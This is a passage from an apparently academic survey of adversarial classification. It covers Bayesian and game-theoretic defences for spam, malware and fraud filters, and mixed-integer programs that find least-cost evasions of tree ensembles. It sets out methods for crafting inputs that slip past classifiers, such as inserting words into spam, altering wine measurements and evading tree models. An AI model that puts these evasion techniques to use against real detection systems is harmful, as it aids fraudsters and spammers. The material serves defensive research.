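Naveiro and colleagues found that when the spammer could add two words, the ordinary filter missed all the spam in Ling-Spam and Enron-Spam. The aware filter, sampling half the originals, missed 5.7 per cent on Ling-Spam and 30.5 per cent on Enron-Spam. On Spambase, it reduced missed spam from 60.1 to 18.7 per cent.

These tests favoured the defence because the simulated spammer's gains and costs were exactly the central values of the designer's distributions, some of which were very narrow. For example, the designer put the spammer's gain from a delivered message at 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

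In the harder tests described earlier, the spammer's beliefs about getting caught differed from the designer's guess. When the spammer behaved almost as expected, the uncertain filter with a narrow spread did about as well as one that treated the guess as exact. A wide spread reduced accuracy in this case because the designer was allowing for larger deviations than occurred. Even when the spammer's beliefs were far from the guess, the uncertain filter's accuracy stayed above 0.89.

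The departures came from the same family of distributions that the uncertain filter assumed, which could have favoured it. Naveiro and colleagues therefore repeated the test with departures drawn uniformly from an interval, and accuracy still stayed above 0.87. But in both tests the departures were centred on the designer's guess and affected only one quantity. Neither test covers a designer who is systematically wrong about the spammer's costs, or a spammer who replaces words when the designer expects them to add words.

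### Sampling the original of an altered program

For classifiers that do not model the inputs, the average over possible originals described earlier needs a way to find those originals. Gallego and colleagues run the attack forwards and keep the cases that end up near the observed input:

1. Draw an input x from a model of unaltered inputs, and draw its class from the classifier's probabilities for x.
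2. If the class is malicious, draw the adversary's gains and beliefs and compute the change that this adversary would make. Otherwise, leave x as it is.
3. Keep x if the result is close enough to the observed input x′.

This is approximate Bayesian computation, a general technique for inferring causes when a process is easy to simulate but its probabilities are hard to calculate. The sampler can require an exact match when there are only a few binary features. Exact matches are rare when there are many features, so it then compares summaries of the two inputs and accepts small differences.

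In the four-word example, simulating 10,000 emails, half of them spam, would on average produce the message "free, agenda, invoice" 3,600 times from spam and 100 times from innocent mail. Counting the classes of these 3,700 emails gives the correct 97 per cent probability that the message is malicious. Gallego and colleagues discard the class drawn in the first step and average the classifier's output for the original emails, which gives the 88 per cent calculated earlier. Keeping the class would correct the error without extra computation.

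The experiment used Windows programs, half of them malware, described by 76 binary features. The task was to tell trojans, adware, viruses and harmless programs apart. A simple regression classifier had an accuracy of 0.68 on unaltered programs and 0.52 when the adversary could change one feature of each malicious program. With the sampler, accuracy under attack rose to 0.66. The sampler compared programs on the 12 features that mattered most to the classifier, and as few as five sampled originals were enough to improve on the undefended classifier.

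Gallego and colleagues also tried a simpler defence that treats every input one change away from x′ as an equally likely original. Its accuracy was 0.52, no better than with no defence. The improvement therefore came from modelling which change the adversary would want to make, rather than just knowing that someone might have changed a feature. As in the spam tests, however, the designer's distributions were centred on the simulated adversary's true values. The test of the defence also covered only one changed feature, although four changes reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.42.

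### The adversary as a random channel

The random channel p(x′ | x) of Arce and colleagues can represent any of these uncertain adversaries. For the spammers at the start of this section, the channel leaves "free" unchanged with probability q and changes it to "free, agenda, invoice" with probability 1 − q. Arce and colleagues defend Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible weight settings.

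One defence works while the classifier is in use, by inferring what the original might have been. In its simplest version, every training example xᵢ is a candidate original with weight

p(x′ | xᵢ) / Σₖ p(x′ | xₖ),

and the prediction is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs for the candidates. Two established defences are closely related. Purification replaces a suspicious input with one estimate of the original and classifies that, which ignores any doubt about which original is right. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the classifier's answers. Arce and colleagues prove that a version of smoothing follows from their framework if the channel only adds Gaussian noise, all originals are equally likely beforehand, and the network has a single setting of its weights. Smoothing therefore needs no theory of what the adversary wants.

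In the other defence, the designer draws altered versions of each training example from the channel and trains the network to label them correctly. The designer then doesn't need to infer anything when the classifier is in use, or to model how common each input is. Adversarial training is the limiting case in which the channel always produces the most damaging change and the network has a single setting of its weights. The two defences generally give different predictions, even with the same channel.

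Arce and colleagues tested two defences, MIX and onPure, on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. MIX is applied during training and uses a mixture of attacks. onPure is applied when the network is in use, and it also gives more weight to network settings that explain the observed input well. The attacks in the tests followed the gradient of the network's error for one or 50 steps and could move an image by a Euclidean distance of at most 2.

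| Model | Unaltered images | One-step attack | 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| MIX | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| onPure | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The comparison with adversarial training is less impressive than it looks because the baseline trained on an equal mix of unaltered images and one-step attacks, whereas stronger versions use multi-step attacks. But MIX did not train on multi-step attacks either. It used noisy copies of the images 40 per cent of the time and one-step attacks with three different aims the rest of the time. A closer comparison is a model trained on the same mix as the baseline, but with random noise added to the attacked images. That model reached 0.67 against the 50-step attack, so most of MIX's advantage over the baseline seems to come from the randomness and little from the variety of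 attacks.

The 0.81 for onPure is the best result against the strong attack, but the defence is slow on images. Classifying one image took 2.47 seconds instead of 1.6 milliseconds, even though the defence considered only 100 training images as candidate originals. On data with few features, such as measurements of wines, it took about five times as long as an ordinary prediction, which might be acceptable for screening loan applications. The 0.81 also depends on what the attacker targets. An attack computed against the network alone would understate the danger from an attacker who also plans around the inference step.

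### Doubt about the model does not protect it

A Bayesian model represents uncertainty about its own parameters, but *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows that this does not make it hard to attack, contrary to what some researchers had hoped. The paper's attacks need only samples from the model's predictions, and can change either the prediction or the confidence assigned to it.

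In one example, a winery slightly misreports the chemical measurements of a wine to a rating agency. Under the true measurements, the agency's model gives almost no chance that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 on a scale from 3 to 8. Changing the measurements by a Euclidean distance of 0.7 raises that probability to more than 0.9. The attacker doesn't need full knowledge of the model. In a related test, attacks designed for a different network architecture worked nearly as well, and an attacker who knew only the seven most informative of the eleven measurements still came close to the target. These attacks limited the distance between the true and reported measurements, but did not require the reported combination to be possible in a real wine.

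Attacks on confidence matter because many systems send uncertain cases to a person. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua trained a network on handwritten digits and also showed it images of letters, which it should have found unfamiliar. On unaltered images, its uncertainty was low for digits and high for letters. Changes of size 0.5 nearly removed the difference. Making the network doubt a digit was easier than making it confident about a letter. Making a system confident in a wrong answer is more useful to a fraudster because it avoids human review, while making it doubt correct answers could flood reviewers with legitimate cases.

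The model's uncertainty fails here because it reflects what the training data leave unresolved, and those data include no adversary. Only a model of how inputs change, such as a channel or a simulated spammer, adds the missing information. An adversary may also tamper with a Bayesian model's training data, which makes even the starting probabilities wrong. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) examines this kind of attack.

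### What past attacks reveal about the attacker

All these methods require the designer to supply distributions for the adversary's aims and costs. Observed attacks are an obvious source, and *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) studies how much they reveal. It describes an attacker by its knowledge of the classifier, the changes it can make and its objective, then searches for the combination that best reproduces the attacks a defender has seen.

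Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a defender who knows two of the attacker's three characteristics (knowledge, capabilities and objectives) still can't deduce the third from one optimal attack, because some value of the third will always make that attack optimal. In experiments with linear models, the inferred attackers reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly but often bore little resemblance to the real attackers. On synthetic data, the score for recovering the attacker's capabilities fell from a perfect 1 with two features to 0.07 with sixteen, where 0 means no better than the initial guess. Defenders can learn more from attacks on models with curved decision rules, because the best attack then varies from input to input. For such models, Choi and colleagues could recover capabilities and objectives almost exactly on synthetic data, but not the attacker's knowledge.

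An inferred attacker can be good enough for training a defence even when the inference is wrong. When Choi and colleagues trained classifiers against the inferred attackers, they mostly obtained 90 to 100 per cent of the improvement that knowing the true attacker would have brought, though that improvement was often small. The method also requires the original version of each attacked input, which a spam filter never has, and assumes that the defender knows the general form of the attacker's problem.

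In the four-word filter example, a wrong guess about the spammer's evasion value can be harmless. A spammer who turns "free" into "free, agenda, invoice" could have a value of 4.5 or 40, but the messages are the same either way, and so is the filter's update. The value matters once the designer changes the filter. If the minimum evasion cost is then 5, a spammer with a value of 4.5 gives up and sends "free" unaltered, while one with a value of 40 adopts the new disguise. The designer could not have predicted which would happen from messages sent under the old filter.

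## Games between classifier and adversary

When a designer changes a spam filter, spammers change their messages, which gives the designer a reason to change the filter again. Game theory studies where such a process can settle. We define a game by listing the players, the strategies open to each, the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies, and what each player knows when choosing.

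In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the defender chooses a classifier, and the adversary chooses a plan A(x) for what to send in place of each malicious input x. In the four-word example, a spammer earns 6 for each delivered message, minus the cost of any added words, and the defender loses 1 for each error. Their interests conflict, but the game is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain does not always equal the other's loss. Added words reduce the spammer's sales without helping the defender, and blocking an innocent email hurts the defender without helping the spammer.

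A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. It suits situations in which each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and makes its best reply. The leader therefore picks the strategy that gives it the best outcome after that reply. In either kind of game, a player may use a mixed strategy, choosing at random among several pure (non-random) strategies with fixed probabilities.

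### Why the players can chase each other forever

The aware filter delivers the plain "free" message, so a spammer who faces it can skip the disguise and avoid its cost of 4. If every spammer makes the best reply to the current filter, and the designer then makes the best reply to the new spam, the four-word game goes as follows.

| Filter | Spam blocked before spammers react | Spam blocked after they react | Innocent mail blocked |
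|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary | 89.3% | 0% | 23% |
| 2. Aware | 92.8% | 0% | 12% |
| 3. Ordinary, but also blocks messages with all four words | 91.5% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 4. Same as filter 2 | 92.8% | 0% | 12% |

From then on, filters 2 and 3 alternate. Each works well until spammers notice it, and then it is nearly useless. Evading the ordinary filter costs spammers an average of 2.82 per message, while evading the aware filter costs 0.08, because most of their mail gets past it unchanged.

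Dalvi and colleagues also found a cycle when they ran a repeated game on Ling-Spam. In each round, the simulated spammer trained a naive Bayes model to imitate the current filter and added the words that would best evade that model. The adversary-aware filter had access to the spammer's model and updated its probabilities accordingly. It did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its utility alternated between two values and the game never reached an equilibrium.

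The cause was a change in how strongly individual words indicated legitimate mail. The spammer added the strongest indicators, which made them common in spam, so the next naive Bayes model no longer counted them as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammer then switched to other words. The original words disappeared from spam, became strong indicators of legitimate mail again, and were the best words to add a round later.

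The defender did well in that experiment partly because the filter always responded to the spammer's latest plan before errors were counted. This corresponds to looking only at the column in the table above for spam blocked before spammers react.

### When an equilibrium exists and why it is hard to find

Dalvi and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 covers games in which the adversary either can turn x into x′ at a cost of 1 or cannot do so at all. Such a game always has a Nash equilibrium that an algorithm can find in time polynomial in the number of possible inputs. They omit the proof for lack of space. The claim about speed is the more informative part, because any game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomise.

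Even that speed is of limited use, because the number of possible inputs doubles with each additional word, and the algorithm needs the exact probability of every input.

With general costs, finding an equilibrium is hard because there are so many possible classifiers. A classifier can label each message either way, so n words allow 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers, which is 65,536 for four words and more than four billion for five. The best general algorithms that Dalvi and colleagues knew of could take time exponential in the number of strategies. They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally and gives no guidance for when the opponent doesn't. They left open the general existence and form of equilibria and studied one move by each side instead.

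Later work made the problem manageable by restricting the classifiers, changing the order of moves or simplifying the payoffs.

### Committing to a rule

Suppose the designer of the four-word filter commits to blocking every message that contains "free" and delivering everything else. Spammers cannot remove the word, so no change they make to a blocked message will get it delivered.

| Filter | Spam blocked if unaltered | Spam blocked after best reply | Innocent mail blocked | Overall error after best reply |
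|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | 0% | 23% | 61.5% |
| Aware | 3.5% | 0% | 12% | 56% |
| Blocks "free" | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

No other fixed rule does better against spammers who respond optimally. If the filter delivered even one version of the "free" message, at least 28 per cent of all spam could switch to it at a worthwhile cost, while blocking every version stops only 20 per cent of innocent mail. Blocking some of the messages without "free" doesn't help either, because it would mostly push spam into neighbouring messages or else stop more innocent mail than spam.

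The rule is a Stackelberg solution but not part of a Nash equilibrium. Once spammers stop using disguises, the ordinary filter would have an error rate of 16.9 per cent, so the designer is tempted to switch back to it, but doing so would restart the cycle. The designer gets the 20 per cent result only by keeping the rule, which may be difficult for an organisation that retrains its filter automatically on recent mail.

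### Training as a bilevel program

With thousands of words, nobody can find the best commitment by listing rules. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, wrote the search as a bilevel program, an optimisation problem that contains another one. The outer problem chooses the weights w of a linear classifier to

minimise Σ loss(w·x) over innocent x + Σ loss(w·x̃) over malicious x + λ Σ|wⱼ|.

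The last term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero. The classifier labels an input innocent if w·x is zero or less. For each malicious input x, the inner problem sets x̃ to the least-cost evasion of x against the weights w, or to x itself if that evasion would exceed the attacker's budget. Ordinary training uses x in place of x̃ and so ignores that the attacks depend on the weights.

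Li and Vorobeychik turn the two levels into one mixed-integer linear program. They begin with a list of possible attacks. A binary variable zₐᵢ is 1 if attacker i uses attack a, and another, r_b, is 1 if the classifier labels attack b innocent. Writing cₐᵢ for the cost of attack a to attacker i, and M for a very large number, they require for every attack b on the list that

Σₐ zₐᵢcₐᵢ ≤ c_bᵢ + M(1 − r_b).

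If attack b evades the classifier, the last term is zero, so the attacker's chosen attack cannot cost more than b. If b fails, the right side is so large that the constraint has no effect. Together, these constraints force every attacker to use the cheapest attack that works.

A complete list of attacks would contain every possible message, so constraint generation builds the list gradually. The program trains a classifier against a short list, then a separate search finds each attacker's best reply to that classifier and adds any new attacks to the list. The process stops when the search finds no new attacks.

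The four-word example illustrates this if we count errors and allow any rule. With an empty list, training gives the ordinary filter. Spammers' best replies include "free, agenda, invoice" and "free, meeting, agenda". With these on the list, training produces a filter that blocks "free" unless "meeting" and "invoice" are also present. Spammers then add those two words, at a cost of 5 for the plain message. Once these disguises are on the list, the best filter blocks every message with "free", and the process ends.

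To keep the number of attackers manageable, Li and Vorobeychik group the malicious messages into 100 clusters and represent each cluster by its average. Using 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the best results available. They tested the method on Enron emails, Ling-Spam and a collection of internet advertisements, against attackers with a modification budget of 5 or 20 and a limit of 5 or 10 queries. In every case, it made fewer errors than a standard support vector machine and two versions of an earlier Stackelberg method. The comparison favoured the new method because it had been trained against the kind of attacker used in the test, whereas the earlier method assumes a different kind.

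The extended version, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), describes the method as exact. The optimization program is exact, but clustering the attackers and searching approximately for their responses can each change the solution. The paper also covers attackers who want to look as innocent as possible for the cost of their modifications, not just cross the threshold. The program scales only to dozens of features. Repeatedly retraining on the evasions found so far performed nearly as well and handled thousands of features.

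### Swapping one feature for another

The rule that blocks "free" works only if the spammer needs that word. If "complimentary" sells the product equally well, the spammer can evade the rule by changing one word, and the share of spam blocked falls from 80 per cent to zero.

Li and Vorobeychik call this feature cross-substitution. It also occurs outside email. Several Unix commands can display a file, for example, so a detector that looks for one of them in malicious scripts will miss the others. Their cost function gives each feature i a set Fᵢ of acceptable substitutes:

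c(x, x′) = Σᵢ minⱼ aᵢ|x′ⱼ − xᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the attacker and j ranges over the features in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed. Suppose a spammer replaces "money" with "cash". A cost based on distance counts two changes, one word removed and one added. Under the new function the swap costs nothing, because "cash" now does the work that "money" did.

Evasion affects how many features a filter should use. Designers usually discard weak features to avoid overfitting. On Enron mail, Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes, a neural network and two kinds of support vector machine using between 5 and 1,000 words as features. When spammers could evade the filter, achieving the lowest error tended to require more words than on unaltered mail, since spammers might replace a word the filter checked with one it had discarded. The bilevel program also spread its weight over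 more features as the attacker's query budget grew.

A simpler remedy is to merge substitutes into one feature that records whether any of them is present. This often beat the earlier Stackelberg method on Enron mail but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. It also requires the designer to know the substitutes in advance.

Recent bilevel models let the adversary make more general changes, but this gives it too much freedom. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) represents an email as a list of 128 numbers computed by a language model. It compares two changes to a phishing email. A light rewording has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, where 1 means identical, and a string of meaningless letters has a similarity of 0.735. The meaningless string evades the classifier more easily, so an unrestricted adversary would prefer it, and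 the classifier would train against messages that no criminal would send.

Their program therefore requires the altered email to stay above a chosen similarity, such as 0.9. It also makes the pessimistic assumption that an adversary with several equally good attacks uses the one that hurts the defender most. The designer then doesn't need to know how spammers choose between "agenda" and "invoice" when both cost 2. Benfield and colleagues report that their program performs better on average than the unrestricted version. The similarity threshold is hard to set, however, because a defender rarely has both the original and the altered version of a real spam email. Other researchers are working on speed, as in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026).

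### When the adversary moves first

A filter that retrains every night can react to whatever spammers are doing. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, therefore make the adversary the leader. The adversary chooses how to transform its inputs, knowing that the defender will see the change and retrain. The defender keeps the same type of classifier throughout, since adjusting a model takes much less work than replacing it.

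One of their examples has a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a message comes from a blacklisted address. The feature is present in 80 per cent of malicious messages and 10 per cent of innocent ones, and 80 per cent of all mail is malicious. The adversary can hide the feature in a share T of the messages that have it, but hiding it reduces the profit from those messages.

If blocking an innocent message is three times as bad as missing a malicious one, the adversary does best by hiding the feature about 59 per cent of the time (T = 19/32). Hiding it more often would make unflagged mail so suspicious that the defender would block everything. If blocking an innocent message is six times as bad, the best choice is T = 13/16. A flag is then too weak as evidence to justify blocking anything, so the defender delivers all mail, and a feature that separated the classes well at the start becomes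 worthless.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues propose choosing features by how well they work at equilibrium. In one of their examples, a numeric feature averages 5 in innocent inputs and 1 in malicious ones, and a classifier that uses it starts with an error rate of 0.2 per cent. When the adversary can change the feature without penalty, the equilibrium error is around 20 per cent. Small penalties hardly reduce this error, but penalties above a certain level reduce it sharply. A lender could use such a calculation to decide whether to verify loan applicants' home ownership, since verification makes ownership harder to fake.

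To find the equilibrium, they search over transformations with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. Each step requires retraining the classifier, so they also give a faster approximation that treats features one at a time.

### Randomised classifiers

A designer who can commit to a randomized rule may do better than with any deterministic one. In the four-word example, one such filter delivers every message without "free". If a message contains "free", the filter always blocks it when at most one of the other three words is present, blocks it with probability 2/3 when two are present, and blocks it with probability 1/3 when all three are.

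Each extra word now raises a spammer's chance of delivery by at most a third, which is worth 2 to the spammer. Every word costs at least 2, so spammers gain nothing by adding words. The filter blocks 78.7 per cent of spam and 16.3 per cent of innocent mail, so its overall error is 18.8 per cent instead of 20. The improvement comes from innocent senders who write "free" in otherwise ordinary business email.

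The lottery has weaknesses that the fixed rule lacks. A spammer who sends three copies of "free, agenda, invoice" to the same person has a 70 per cent chance that at least one arrives. If the disguise costs 4 in total rather than 4 per copy, using it becomes worthwhile again. The lottery also relies on spammers working out whether a disguise is worthwhile. If they kept their old disguises out of habit, they would lose money, but the filter would block only 53 per cent of spam.

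Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, analyse a defender who switches at random between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The defender uses the first with probability p. A targeted attacker prepares an input to fool one of them. The attack always works if the defender happens to use that classifier, and otherwise works with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker's chance of success is

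(1 − Δ) + pΔ when attacking the first classifier, and 1 − pΔ when attacking the second.

The attacker picks the larger of the two, so the defender should make them equal by setting p to 1/2, even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2. Two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, which limits the benefit. If each has an error rate of 5 per cent, they disagree on at most 10 per cent of inputs, and a targeted attack succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. Vorobeychik and Li warn against reading this as a case for using bad classifiers.

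Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, they find that the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier. They suggest that ordinary spam is closer to this case and phishing aimed at a particular person is closer to the targeted case. But their model assigns no cost to altering an input, so the analysis leaves out the deterrent effect that makes the four-word lottery work.

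### Random thresholds on the attacker's reward

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio ask which classifiers appear in a Nash equilibrium when the defender can choose any classifier. An attack v earns the attacker a reward R(v) even if the defender detects it, but detection carries a fixed penalty. For example, a malicious app may steal data before the store removes it, but it loses its future income once removed.

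In most cases no pure equilibrium exists, because each side could exploit a predictable opponent. The defender can limit itself to rules that flag every input whose reward to an attacker is above a threshold, and draw the threshold at random. With V possible inputs, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from 2^V to V + 1, or from 65,536 to 17 when V is 16.

In a small example with invented numbers, apps show one of three patterns of behaviour, worth 1, 2 and 3 to a thief. Half of all apps are malicious. A detected thief loses 4 and the defender gains 4. The defender loses 5 for each false alarm.

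| Reward to a thief | Honest apps with this pattern | Malicious apps with this pattern | Chance of detection | Thief's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 37.5% | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 50% | 1 |

The defender flags nothing half the time, only the third pattern a quarter of the time, and the second and third patterns in the remaining quarter. This makes all three patterns equally profitable for a thief. Malicious apps appear in the second and third patterns in the same proportions as honest apps, with 1.25 malicious apps for each honest one. At that ratio, the expected benefit of flagging either pattern equals the expected loss from false alarms, so the defender has no reason to flag either more or less often.

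Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their model doesn't fit spam filtering, because a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau remove this restriction by letting the payoffs for detected and undetected attacks be any functions of the input. They also drop the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's objective. In their Bayesian game, the defender knows only how likely each attacker type is. They say the only earlier game of this kind with an unknown objective dealt with regression rather than classification.

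Their solution requires only one number for each type, the highest average payoff Gᵢ that the defender will let type i earn. If an attack v earns type i the amount uᵢ(v) when undetected and costs it dᵢ(v) when detected, the lowest detection probability that enforces all these limits is

π(v) = the largest of 0 and [uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ] / [uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)] over all types i.

The defender then picks the limits that best balance losses from attacks against false alarms. Training needs a sample of labelled cases and their payoffs, but no separate model of how common each input is.

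Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with 284,807 European card transactions, 0.17 per cent of them fraudulent. A thief gains the amount of the transaction if undetected and nothing otherwise, so the formula becomes 1 − G/amount, or 0 for amounts below G. The bank flags a €700 payment about 90 per cent of the time if a false alarm costs it 0.6 per cent of the transaction, and about 10 per cent of the time if a false alarm costs 7.4 per cent. At the lower false-alarm cost, a thief gains at most about €70 per attempt on average, however large the payment. The example uses simulated thieves and only one feature, the amount, so it shows the shape of the policy but not how well it would work at a bank.

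### Which game fits

Benfield and colleagues let the defender lead because the classifier is already in place when the adversary tries to evade it, and the adversary can observe how it behaves. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues have the adversary lead. Either assumption can fit the same system, depending on which side is slower to change. For example, a lender leads if its credit rule stays fixed for a year, while a spammer leads when running a month-long campaign against a filter that updates daily.

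The order of moves matters less when the interests of the two sides are almost exactly opposed. In Roussillon and Loiseau's game, the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the best guaranteed result against any attacker, so it remains a good choice even if the attacker sees it before moving. The four-word game lacks this property, because if both sides moved at once, the designer would abandon the rule that blocks "free".

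The models also differ in how much they depend on attackers optimising, which real attackers often don't seem to do. The rule that blocks "free" gives the same result whatever spammers do, as long as they need the word. A lottery or a cycle of best replies requires spammers to notice the current filter and calculate a response to it.

Strategic classification applies the same mathematics to people who change their features to get a better decision, such as loan applicants, many of whom are honest. The lender commits to a rule, and applicants then change whichever features are worth changing. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) shows that letting the lender randomise over classifiers never increases its expected error, since it can still put all the probability on one classifier. In experiments, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming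 the system was neither very easy nor very hard. The mixtures kept this advantage when applicants shared what they had learned, whereas such sharing defeats a lender who relies on keeping a fixed rule secret. No efficient way to train these mixtures is known yet. Randomising is also harder to justify for loans than for spam filtering, because two applicants with identical records could get different decisions.

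## Tree ensembles: exact evasion by mixed-integer programming

In all these games, the adversary must find its best reply to the classifier. For naive Bayes and linear classifiers, this is a form of the knapsack problem, which is usually quick to solve. But many classifiers for tabular data are tree ensembles, whose scores are not a sum of separate contributions from each feature.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether an account is less than 12 months old, and each result determines the next test. Every path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble passes the input through many trees and adds up the numbers. Random forests train their trees separately on random samples of the data. Gradient boosting, implemented in the popular program XGBoost, builds the trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors of those before it.

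Suppose that two trees replace the naive Bayes filter in the four-word example, and that a total below zero means malicious.

| Tree | Message | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lacks "free" | 2 |
| 1 | has "free", "agenda" and "invoice" | 2 |
| 1 | has "free" but lacks "agenda" or "invoice" | −2 |
| 2 | has "meeting" | 1 |
| 2 | lacks "meeting" | −1 |

The message with only "free" scores −3. Adding either "agenda" or "invoice" alone doesn't change the score, but adding both raises it to 1 and gets the message delivered at a cost of 4. The gain from adding a word now depends on which other words are present, so the spammer can't treat the words as items with fixed gains.

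### Why gradients do not help

With numeric features, each leaf covers a box, meaning a range of values for each feature. The score is constant while the input stays in the same leaf of every tree, and it jumps when the input crosses into another leaf. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so an attacker can't use it to choose how to change the features.

Methods that don't need gradients can also get stuck. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) shows that an attack that follows the boundary between the classes in small steps can stop in a corner, where every such step either undoes the evasion or moves further from the original. A closer evasion may exist in another box, but the attack would need a larger step to reach it.

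### Finding any evasion can be hard

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove that the problem is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT to it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three conditions and at least one must hold. For example, a clause might require that "agenda" is present, "meeting" is present or "invoice" is absent.

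Each clause becomes a tree that checks the clause's three conditions in turn and returns 1 if any holds and 0 otherwise. The classifier gives the desired label only if the trees' outputs sum to the number of trees. An input with that label exists exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses.

This result is stronger than the one for naive Bayes. A spammer facing a linear filter can add every helpful word to check whether any disguise works, and only finding the minimum-cost disguise is hard. With trees, finding any disguise that works can be hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within even a large multiple of the minimum unless P = NP. Rounding the leaf values doesn't make the problem easier, because the proof uses only leaf values of 0 and 1.

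As before, the result concerns the worst case. Real ensembles label many inputs innocent. If the adversary may change every feature, any of those inputs is an evasion, so the practical difficulty is finding a low-cost one.

### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues describe the whole ensemble with linear constraints and give the resulting program to a general-purpose solver. The program has five parts.

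1. Each test in a tree compares one feature with a threshold. For every different test "x′ₖ < τ", the program has a binary variable p, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test. An input below one threshold is also below every higher one, so if feature k has thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τₘ, the constraints are p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₘ.

2. Each leaf has a variable l between 0 and 1 that shows whether the input reaches it. In each tree, the leaf variables add up to 1.

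3. Two constraints per test tie the leaves to the tests:

   sum of l over leaves on the "yes" side ≤ p ≤ 1 − sum of l over leaves on the "no" side.

If the input reaches a leaf on the "yes" side, p must be 1, and if it reaches one on the "no" side, p must be 0. If its path does not include the test, these constraints leave p free.

4. If v is the value of a leaf, the altered input evades the classifier when Σ v·l ≥ 0, summed over all leaves of all trees.

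5. The objective is the cost of the change, written in terms of the p variables.

Once every p is 0 or 1, the constraints force every l to be 0 or 1 too, so the solver only has to branch on the tests.

For the objective, the thresholds divide the values of a feature into m + 1 intervals. Within an interval the ensemble's answer doesn't change, so the adversary picks the least costly value there. Let cⱼ be the cost of that value in the interval between τⱼ and τⱼ₊₁. With p₀ fixed at 0 and pₘ₊₁ at 1, the cost of changing the feature is

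Σⱼ cⱼ (pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ),

because the bracket is 1 for the interval that contains x′ₖ and 0 for the others. This expression is linear in the p variables however complicated the cost function is.

| Cost function | Value of cⱼ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 0 for the original interval, 1 for others | sum over features |
| Weighted sum of changes | weight × distance to the interval | sum over features |
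| Euclidean distance | squared distance to the interval | sum over features, which is the squared cost |
| Maximum change | distance to the interval | a bound b that is at least each feature's cost |

The first version of the paper gave each feature value its own variable. That made the Euclidean cost quadratic, and the solver reached its one-hour limit every time. With the revised program, the solver found the optimum for all four costs.

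### A worked example with one tree

The following tree is based on the paper's own illustration. It has three features, and the original input is (0, 0, 0). The root asks whether x₁ < 2. If so, the next question is whether x₂ < 1, and if not, it is whether x₃ < 1. Writing p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three tests and using the sum of changes as the cost, the program is to

minimise 2(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₃)

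subject to l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1,

l₁ + l₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₃ − l₄,

l₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₂,

l₃ ≤ p₃ ≤ 1 − l₄,

−2l₁ + l₂ + v₃l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0.

The third leaf's value, v₃, is 1 in the paper's figure caption but −1 in the printed constraint.

| Leaf | Least costly input | Cost | Value | Evades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −2 | no |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 or −1 | only if the value is 1 |
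| 4 | (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 | yes |

The least-cost evasion raises x₂ to 1, at a cost of 1, whichever sign is right. If the adversary could not change x₂, the minimum cost would be 2 with the caption's value and 3 with the constraint's.

### Whole numbers and relations between features

The interval costs can also handle features that must be whole numbers. To get below a threshold of 2.5, an account age in whole months has to fall to 2, so the analyst uses the cost of changing it to 2. If an interval contains no permitted value, the analyst rules it out by setting its two p variables equal. If the adversary can't change a feature, the analyst fixes its p variables.

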